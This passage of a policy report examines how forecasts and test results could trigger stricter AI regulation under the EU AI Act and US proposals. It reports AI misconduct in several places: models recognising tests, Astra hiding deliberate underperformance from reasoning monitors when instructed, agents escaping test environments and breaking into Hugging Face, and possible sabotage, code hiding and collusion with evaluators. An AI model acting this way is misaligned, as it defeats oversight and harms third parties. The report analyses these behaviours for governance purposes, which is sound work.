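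A regulator could use these estimates to prepare tests, hire specialists or start work on a rule. But nobody's duties change automatically when an estimated date approaches, so the forecasts are currently more like planning documents than triggers. A wide range of dates would also satisfy the Code, though the regulator would learn very little from it.

The value of providers' forecasts of when they will reach a capability tier depends partly on whether anyone checks their accuracy. The Commission's AI Office receives the providers' frameworks, so it could record each estimate and compare it with the date on which the provider reached the tier. This record would take years to build, because each company reaches a new tier only occasionally, but it would be more relevant than a record of forecasts about elections or share prices. The AI Office would also need to check whether the provider itself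 had judged that it had not yet reached the tier, because a company that had predicted too late a date could make its forecast look accurate by delaying that decision.

Companies know about unreleased models and planned training runs, so they should be able to predict capabilities better than the outside forecasters described earlier. But forecasting is hard when models move quickly from one tier to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first model with a High rating for cybersecurity to February 2026, and OpenAI warned of a possible Critical rating only six months later. A company that had expected two years between the levels would still have had most of its preparations to do.

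### What happened when models reached a threshold

Three activations of stricter safeguards give a sense of how these triggers work in practice.

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High for biology | OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or product | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-6 Astra |
| When the safeguards or rating took effect | May 2025 | July 2025 | Warning on 7 August 2026, confirmed by 1 September |
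| Evidence | Anthropic could not rule out the capability | No definitive proof of the capability | Tests and expert assessments showed the capability |
| Relation to release | At release | At release | Before release on 3 September |
| Earlier public warning | Yes, in February 2025 | Yes, in June 2025 | High rating in February 2026, but no published date for Critical |

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers) and stronger protection for the model's weights.

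Three months before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability its next model would need them. This forecast gave the company a reason to finish the safeguards, but it did not trigger them. Anthropic still waited for the results of tests on the new model.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as High for biology. It called this a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had published its plans the month before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had outlined stronger safeguards and further testing as its models "approached" the High level.

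The Critical rating for cybersecurity began in the same way, but much stronger evidence came to support it. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating. According to OpenAI, experts had found that Astra could break out of a well-protected browser and take control of the computer running it, and could gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. The later cyber-range results also support the rating.

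OpenAI's announcements about the rating rely on tests of Astra itself and cite no forecast. The company still had 27 days between its first warning and the release, and it delayed the release while it strengthened its safeguards. A developer that controls a model's release date can extend the lead time by waiting, so a trigger based on tests can protect the public without a forecast. OpenAI also had a head start because it had been improving its cyber safeguards since February.

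That does not help with dangers that exist before release. Once Astra could break into well-protected systems, a malicious employee or a thief who copied its weights could have used it. The model could also have caused damage by itself during training or testing. That summer, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so a model could do real damage without reaching the company's trigger level.

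OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, one part of the response, added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and concluded that it needed safeguards beyond those in its existing framework. The Critical trigger therefore worked, but OpenAI had to decide on part of its response after the trigger had been activated.

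In all three cases, the companies acted before they had proof, as the cost-loss rule recommends when the possible harm is large. It is hard to tell whether either of the first two cases was a false alarm, because neither company had established whether its model could do what the threshold described.

When Anthropic (2026) explained its change of policy in February, it wrote that fixed capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards on its own models but was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act. A regulator that had to prove a model was dangerous before imposing duties would face the same difficulty. It could act sooner if the developer instead had to show that the model was safe enough.

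Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests alone do not show that the risk is high. Slower studies with people in laboratories might settle the question, but by the time they finish, the company has more powerful models. If no new model can be shown to be low-risk, the company has to keep the safeguards on permanently, and further biology tests are useful mainly for detecting when a model reaches the next threshold.

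### Why a failed test proves little

The most basic error is poor elicitation. Hobbhahn and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1 31st of 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from, came fifth. R1 had repeatedly reached its output limit while still reasoning, before it gave an answer. It scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro, so under the suggested procedure its developer would have stopped after that first benchmark and the model would have avoided the stricter tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and describe their results as a proof of concept. They could recognise it easily because R1 was well known, but a tester might have believed the same score from an unfamiliar model.

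Companies make similar mistakes. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage companies from deliberately getting low scores, because customers compare models by their benchmark results. This argument is sensible for general benchmarks but much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, since no company gains customers by advertising that its model is good at making weapons. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that if the regulator gets a better result with the methods the company said it used, the regulator's result should count. This rule would apply to both kinds of test.

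Even well-run tests leave uncertainty when they include few attempts. If a model fails a task in all of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is easy for multiple-choice questions, but very expensive for a hacking task that takes hours or an experiment that requires a laboratory.

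The problem is worse for behaviour that is rare in each conversation, because a popular model has billions of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to predict such behaviour from a small test. For each question in the test, they estimate the probability that the model would respond in the harmful way if someone asked it again and again. Even when no harmful answer appears in the test, some questions come closer to producing one than others. The highest of these probabilities, $p_{\max}$, tends to rise in a regular way with the number of questions $n$:

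$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

Researchers estimate $c$ and $k$ from the riskiest questions in the test, then extend the curve. In the invented example below, the left-hand side halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The first two rows would come from a test of 1,000 questions and the rest from the formula.

| Number of different questions | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any of them |
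|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no harmful answers, but a million questions would include at least one that usually produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as in the test.

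This is one of the more practical uses of forecasting for a regulator, because a developer can do it before release and check the prediction soon afterwards. However, the test questions must resemble those that people will ask. Attackers look for weaknesses deliberately, so they are likely to find a dangerous question sooner than forecast. The method also applies to one fixed model and does not predict what the next one will be able to do.

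A model can gain abilities after it has been tested. The agent that won all the public ARC-AGI-3 games used a model that was already on the market. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting anything a model could do after improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Under version 2.2, the question was whether a model was likely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely available techniques. The company admitted that the effects of later improvements were very difficult to estimate, so its margin for them was partly a guess.

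### Tests that models have seen or can recognise

A high score can mislead too. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test confirmed the result, but a regulator relying only on the public test could not have known whether Astra had solved the problems or remembered the answers. The regulator also could not have used that test to detect further improvement, because no later model could score higher.

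Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the limits of its safety tests. OpenAI also found that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could hide this from monitors that read its written reasoning. The researchers were deliberately trying to make the model evade its monitors, so the finding shows that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it does so unprompted.

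Undetected underperformance would cause a trigger based on test scores to miss some dangerous models. This would be especially harmful under a rule that requires safeguards unless tests rule out a danger, because a low score persuades a company or regulator that the safeguards are unnecessary. Two methods can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Testers can fine-tune a model on the task, which may bring out an ability it had not shown, and they can compare its results with those of similar models and investigate any that are unexpectedly low.

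The difficulty is growing for other abilities as well. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, although its rules required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

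Outside reviewers can check such judgements. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to their safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

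METR's reasons matter more to a regulator than its overall agreement. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability fails once a later model gains that ability, and the company needs working safeguards by then. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so a regulator could not yet be reassured by the absence of a warning about misalignment.

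## The legal steps of reclassification and how long they take

A forecast or test result changes no company's duties until someone with legal authority acts on it. In the EU, how long that takes depends on what the regulator wants to do. A model can enter the stricter tier without any decision by the Commission. Adding a use to the high-risk list means amending an annex of the law, and the European Parliament or the Council (which represents member states' governments) can block the amendment. The routes require different amounts of proof, and only some allow the use of a forecast.

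### How a model enters the stricter tier

The quickest route is the automatic presumption for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before the model passes the threshold, as soon as it is known that it will. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

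An expected capability can therefore count at this step, but only if it is close to certain. A company that has set aside $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations for a training run knows that it will pass the threshold, but one that sees a 30% chance of a much smaller model matching the best ones has nothing to notify. Under the cost-loss rule, a regulator guarding against very large harms might want to hear about the smaller model even if the chance were 2%.

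The smaller model would also be harder to judge once it was finished, because the provider would have to compare its capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The Commission can add benchmarks that would make the threshold clearer to providers, but the only figure in Article 51 is still the one for compute.

The Commission relies on providers to count and report their own compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify compute figures and test results. If the Commission discovers a model that a provider should have reported, it can place the model in the tier on its own initiative.

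A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. A provider might try this for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored well below GPT-4o in the ranking by Hobbhahn and colleagues despite using nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier.

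The burden of proof is therefore on the provider. This suits capability testing, because testers can seldom prove that a model is dangerous. A provider that relied on tests showing no dangerous capability would have to explain why better prompts or tools would not have changed the result. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

### Designation and the scientific panel

A small model with a dangerous speciality would probably never trigger the presumption. The Commission could put it in the tier only by designating it individually, after finding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

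Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the types of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. For compute, the Commission can rely on the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, so it could begin its assessment without the developer's figures, and perhaps before training ends. But Article 51 requires that a model "has" the capabilities or impact. On a plain reading, even a good forecast that a planned model will have them is not enough for designation.

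Designation is also slow to undo. According to the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider must wait six months after the decision before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission has to take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the model in the tier, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. In the earlier cost-loss calculation, the regulator could act on a lower probability if it could soon lift the duties. Here, duties imposed on a false alarm could last well over six months, so the probability needed to act would fall by less than if the Commission could lift them within weeks.

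A "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office, has the lowest standard of evidence. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for the stricter tier, or that it poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of all members. The European Commission recruited 60 experts, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

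The panel's suspicion can rest partly on a forecast. For example, if a model had completed half of a simulated attack, the panel might suspect, based on how similar models have performed, that it could complete the rest with better tools. But the alert must concern a particular model, name a contact at its provider, and describe the relevant facts, so a warning that some company will probably build a dangerous model next year would not qualify.

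The alert allows the Commission to request information or evaluate the model, and the Commission can then designate the model if the evidence is strong enough. The alert itself imposes no duties. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because if the alarm is false, the provider has only had to do some paperwork and give testers access.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use meets two conditions. It must belong to one of the eight areas the list already covers, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and it must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

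Several of the criteria for judging that risk concern the future. Besides a system's likely spread, the Commission has to consider its likely benefits, how far the harm could extend, and whether the system has given rise to "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm. Reports or documented allegations can demonstrate such concerns before anyone has been hurt, and a well-supported forecast could presumably be one of those reports.

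The European Commission's first review of the high-risk list relied on evidence of harm, which left little room for forecasts. The Commission sorted the 3,791 reported incidents into six groups and left the group for hypothetical risks, which had not yet caused any harm, out of its detailed analysis. It examined about 30% of the incidents more closely, and about a third of those, roughly 380, concerned areas on the list.

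The Commission left out press reports of hypothetical risks, which are a poor substitute for a forecast, but it did not replace them with anything better, such as expert estimates of which uses would soon spread. It found many incidents that belonged to a listed area but did not clearly match any listed use, and many of these were political disinformation campaigns. About a fifth of the 547 people and organisations that answered its consultation wanted to add or extend uses or areas. The Commission proposed no additions but marked several uses for monitoring, including debt collection and tenant screening.

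Many member states thought it was too early to change the list because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, and the Commission also wanted practical experience first. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules, which by this reasoning also delays any change to the list, because that experience will not begin to accumulate until December 2027.

A use outside the eight areas cannot be reclassified without new legislation. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to consider whether the list needs new areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission can propose an amendment at any time, but if a new kind of use became dangerous in the autumn of 2028, the next scheduled review of the areas would be in 2032.

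New bans also require legislation, though the ban on "nudification" apps came fairly quickly. The Commission had acknowledged the gap by March 2026, and the ban took effect about nine months later, on 2 December. Lawmakers were already negotiating amendments to the AI Act, so they did not have to wait for a new bill.

Observed harm prompted the ban, but a regulator could act against a new product before anyone had used it to make such an image. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, the ban also covers selling a system whose design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has adequate safeguards.

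### Scrutiny by Parliament and Council

The Commission must adopt a delegated act to add a high-risk use, change the compute threshold or rewrite the criteria for designation. A delegated act is a binding rule that changes or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law without the full legislative process.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and an objection from either stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. The article has no urgent procedure. Parliament or the Council can also take the power away from the Commission at any time.

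AI capabilities can change a lot in three to six months. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its latest rate, about every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can do would roughly triple in six months. This part of the delay is predictable, so a regulator could set its trigger early enough to allow for it, but the consultation and drafting that come first have no time limit.

It is unclear when the Commission can start adding uses to the high-risk list. Article 97 gives it that power from 1 August 2024, but lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the article as coming into force on 2 December 2027. If that date is right and the Commission adopted an act on the first possible day, the new use would join the list in early March 2028, or in early June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. If the Commission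 can act now, the duties for the new use would still not apply before December 2027. Either way, a correct warning in December 2026 about a new high-risk use would have to come at least a year ahead for the duties to apply in time.

A false alarm would take just as long to correct. To remove a use, the Commission has to adopt another delegated act and show that the use no longer poses significant risks and that its removal would not weaken protection overall.

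### How long the steps have taken

The first attempts to use these procedures are better evidence of how long they take than the statutory time limits. The dates below come mainly from the Commission and from the European Parliament's timeline of the Act.

| Step | Starting point | Outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Commission appointed the panel in June 2026 | 10 months |
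| First review of the high-risk list | Incident data ended in May 2025 | Commission published the review in May 2026 | 12 months |
| Compute threshold | Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 | Threshold unchanged in November 2026 | 14 months so far |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | Original date of August 2026 | New date of December 2027 | 16 months |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | First deadline in April 2025 | First standard came out in October 2026 | 18 months |

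Most of the time went on preparation and on building institutions and standards that the Act relied on. None of these delays happened because Parliament and the Council took months to examine a delegated act.

The standards show how the last stage, compliance, can delay all the earlier ones. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Lawmakers cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, was ready.

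Some of these delays should not happen again, so a second attempt ought to be faster than the first. The panel now exists, and because the same technical requirements apply to all high-risk systems, companies with a newly listed use could follow standards written for earlier uses. But preparing each new rule will still take time, and so will any argument over whether it is needed.

Postponement also has a lasting effect because, according to the Future of Life Institute's text, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally subject to them only if their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes no major changes could therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same tool launched a month later.

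Providers of models already in the stricter tier had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it still prefers these as a first step. It can now demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

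### The threshold that governments want to raise

The compute threshold, which dates from 2023, is the best test of how fast the EU can change a rule for all models, because almost everyone involved expected it to change. The recital states that the threshold should be adjusted over time, and Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it "when necessary", which leaves the timing to the Commission.

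In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would present its plan for updating the threshold to member states on 18 September. In early 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months, but that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The European Commission's text of Article 51 still had the old threshold in November.

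If the Commission had adopted a new threshold in early December 2026, it would normally take effect in early March 2027, about a year and a half after the planned briefing. Compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year, so the largest training runs could be around ten times as large by then as in September 2025, and a threshold chosen in that month would already be out of date.

This delay has probably not left the public less protected, because France and Germany want a higher threshold, which would release models from the tier. They want to reduce the burden on their own companies. At $10^{26}$ operations, the level that Erben and colleagues recommended, the law would no longer presume that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3.1 405B belonged in the tier. The delay has mainly meant extra work for companies with older models and for the officials who supervise them.

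The EU could respond more quickly to a dangerous model, because the Commission can designate a single model without a delegated act, and governments might move faster if they were frightened. But lowering the threshold would require the same procedure as raising it, and would be harder to get through the Council because it would add to the burdens that France and Germany want to reduce.

Article 51 of the Act mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason for the European Commission to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has said it aims to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". That aim favours raising the threshold as the leading models grow, even if the abilities of older models remain dangerous.

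Small models with dangerous abilities would then depend on individual designation. LexisNexis describes 2026 priorities that set aside further work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can still use the existing criteria, but it has chosen to work first on changes likely to remove models from stricter regulation, and to postpone work on the criteria that could bring other models under it.

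### A new danger in the top tier

The stricter tier is the highest, so if a model already in it gains a new dangerous ability, the Commission has no higher category to move it into. This was tested in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the companies' test environments. The best-known case is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Both companies' leading models were almost certainly above the compute threshold, and so already in the top tier. Even a correct forecast in the spring of 2026 that agents would escape from their tests and attack other companies therefore could not have triggered a reclassification. The scientific panel could have sent an alert about a concrete risk, but the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June and could not use its own enforcement powers until August.

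After the incidents, the Commission used those powers to request information from both companies. Its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 23 November does not mention a qualified alert. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

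OpenAI responded faster. It paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and in August it paused some internal work with Astra. The August pause resulted from a move from High to Critical under the company's own framework, and the EU Act has no equivalent step. The Code of Practice calls for risk tiers, but each provider defines its own.

A single legal tier may be enough if the duties within it become more demanding as models become more dangerous. Providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and measures that are adequate for a weak model would not be adequate for Astra. The Commission can also order a company to do more without reclassifying the model. This is flexible, but nobody has fixed in advance which discovery leads to which measure, so the Commission and the company have to work that out after the discovery, while the model is running.

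It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the law. If they are right, another tier would not have helped, because the agents did their damage before the duties would have applied. Under the early notification requirement, the Commission would know that a powerful model was coming but would not control how the company tested it.

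### Updating the rules in the United States

US states that regulate frontier models have left less of the updating to officials. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, so a year of rapid AI progress could pass between a recommendation and a new definition.

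New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, also sets its compute threshold in the statute. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will report on frontier AI every year. These reports will be more frequent than the EU's review of high-risk areas, which happens every four years, but they will not bind any company.

A federal agency with the power to make rules would not necessarily be quicker. It normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them before it issues a final rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. At the average pace, an agency that started work on a rule when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would finish it in the spring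 of 2027.

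## Rules that let a warning take effect at once

Legislators can shorten the wait by deciding on the response before any warning arrives. The regulator described at the start took a year to act on nine months' warning, and spent six months of that year bringing the rule into force. If the law already set out the duties and the regulator only had to give a month's notice, the process would take seven months and finish two months early. Two researchers have proposed such systems for AI. Aid agencies and US drug regulators already use similar ones.

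### Abaluck's forecast trigger

Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency, or an outside body working for it, would run AI forecasters that use inside information to estimate the risk of specified disasters over several periods of up to a year. Companies above a compute or capability threshold would have to keep auditable records and give the forecasters access. The companies would also need authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded a set level.

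The forecasting models, which Abaluck calls evaluators, would come from several developers, and the companies would not know which ones the agency was using. This would make it harder for a company's own models to collude with the evaluators. If a Claude model read OpenAI's code, Anthropic could learn how OpenAI builds its models. To protect such trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers with no outgoing network connection and output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

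Every forecast would have to specify five things. Abaluck illustrates them with a future OpenAI model.

| What the forecast specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world |
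| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The causal role would probably be the hardest to judge, because investigators might establish that an attacker had used GPT-7 but not whether another model would have worked just as well. Also, if OpenAI responds to a warning by adding the safeguards, the forecast's condition is never met and nobody can score it. Warnings that companies act on would therefore add nothing to the evaluators' record.

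To build that record, Abaluck would have evaluators first predict more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and changes in company valuations. They would then move on to events more closely related to disasters, such as minor biosecurity failures or a model's success at persuading people to buy a product or to exercise that day. They would also predict how much a model can speed up the training of other models. Abaluck cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small network about 52-fold, compared with fourfold for a skilled person. Evaluators could predict the result of repeating this with larger networks.

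Until the evaluators matched superforecasters on these questions, the agency would supplement their estimates with less frequent estimates from people. AI systems have since roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions, but probably not on the conditional questions this trigger needs.

If the headline probability crossed the threshold and development paused, a thorough audit would follow. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This gives the pause a clear condition for ending without setting a date. But a pause does not in itself make a model safer, so the forecast would fall only if, for example, the company improved its safeguards or the audit showed that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. Otherwise the pause could last indefinitely.

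Abaluck leaves the level of the line to later analysis, and other choices matter almost as much. One suggestion is to use the highest of the separate risks as the headline figure. If the line were 5% and three independent dangers each had a 4% chance, the headline figure of 4% would not trigger stricter regulation, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11.5%. Each time horizon would also need its own line, because a steady risk that reaches 10% over a year is less than 0.9% in any one month. The agency would also need a rule for when evaluators disagree. Acting on the highest estimate would cause more false alarms, while acting on the median would ignore a danger that only one evaluator had noticed.

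Companies might hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges under existing laws on false statements and obstruction. Models might also hide code from evaluators without the company's knowledge. Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent this and wants evaluators to account for it in their forecasts, which would be hard to do well.

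To choose a response, the regulator needs to know how much each possible measure would reduce the risk. The evaluators would estimate only the risk if the company carried on as planned, so even an accurate forecast would not be enough. Abaluck acknowledges that estimates of each measure's effect would be more useful, but expects them to depend heavily on the measure's details.

### A warning system modelled on bank supervision

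After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and provided for higher requirements when lending grew unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for the models that AI companies use internally, which are often more capable than the public versions and subject to fewer rules.

In the first layer of the system, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would tell a government clearing house about dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. The clearing house would pass each report to specialists who are independent of the company concerned and have a plan agreed in advance. They might, for instance, cut off the model's network access. The clearing house could also spot problems that no single company would see, such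 as a way of bypassing safeguards that works on two companies' models.

The second layer sets safeguards according to three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here $C$ is effective training compute, $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry, respectively. The second measure counts hours of expert testing, with more weight given to independent testers and to those with fuller access. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

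Mehta describes a hypothetical Model X, trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, with autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives an ECAR of $3.15 \times 10^{25}$, below the illustrative threshold of $5 \times 10^{25}$ for the strictest tier. But the company has revealed only some of the tools the model can use, so the regulator uses the highest plausible values for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, which puts the model in the strictest tier.

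The company has also logged 1,680 hours of testing, but its own staff did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360. The weighted total is 588 hours, short of the 1,000 the tier requires. Model X also scores 0.62 for consistency, below the required 0.75. The company must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing code that feeds into products, stop adding users and tools, and arrange independent tests.

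Using the top of the range is a good idea for other triggers too. It gives companies a reason to disclose more, since Model X could leave the strictest tier if better information confirmed the original estimates.

Safeguards would also tighten across the industry when progress sped up and relax when it slowed. Mehta's Capability Surge Index would track how fast the leading companies' combined ECAR was growing, along with benchmark trends and any dangerous-capability thresholds that models had crossed. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to follow it. A sufficiently worrying test result could tighten the controls on its own. All these signals come from existing models, so the system would usually give less lead time than a good forecast.

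The index has a weakness because its main component, $A$, is relative, so the most autonomous model always has an $A$ of 1, however autonomous it becomes. If every model became twice as autonomous with no extra compute, no model's ECAR would change. If only a rival's model became twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's ECAR would halve, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. Regulators would have to use the benchmark trends and test results to detect these changes in autonomy.

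Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Bank regulators responded by barring banks from using a figure for their risky assets that is below 72.5% of the standard calculation. AI companies would similarly have to publish both their own figure and a standard one, and let outsiders audit them. Governments could also abuse the system, for example by using safety reports for surveillance or by punishing companies that had fallen out of favour. Mehta would therefore limit how officials can use the data, let courts review important decisions, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

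Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but an AI model's abilities have no such accounts. Investors constantly reassess banks, and a central bank can lend to them in a crisis, but nobody can reverse the spread of a misaligned model in the same way. Precise-looking figures could therefore create false confidence. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot because the US agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to demand these reports.

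### Aid released before a flood

Aid agencies have used forecast-based triggers for years. As PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action* explains, they agree on the funding, the plan and the trigger in advance, so that help can start as soon as a forecast meets the trigger. In 2025 they did this 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

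*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross designed one of these triggers. If a flood became likely enough, its staff would hand out water containers and purification tablets, dig drainage trenches and move food to higher ground. Its managers would accept these steps being unnecessary about half the time. They rejected automatic evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept even one unnecessary evacuation. The one-half figure is rough, since people often say 50% when they are unsure.

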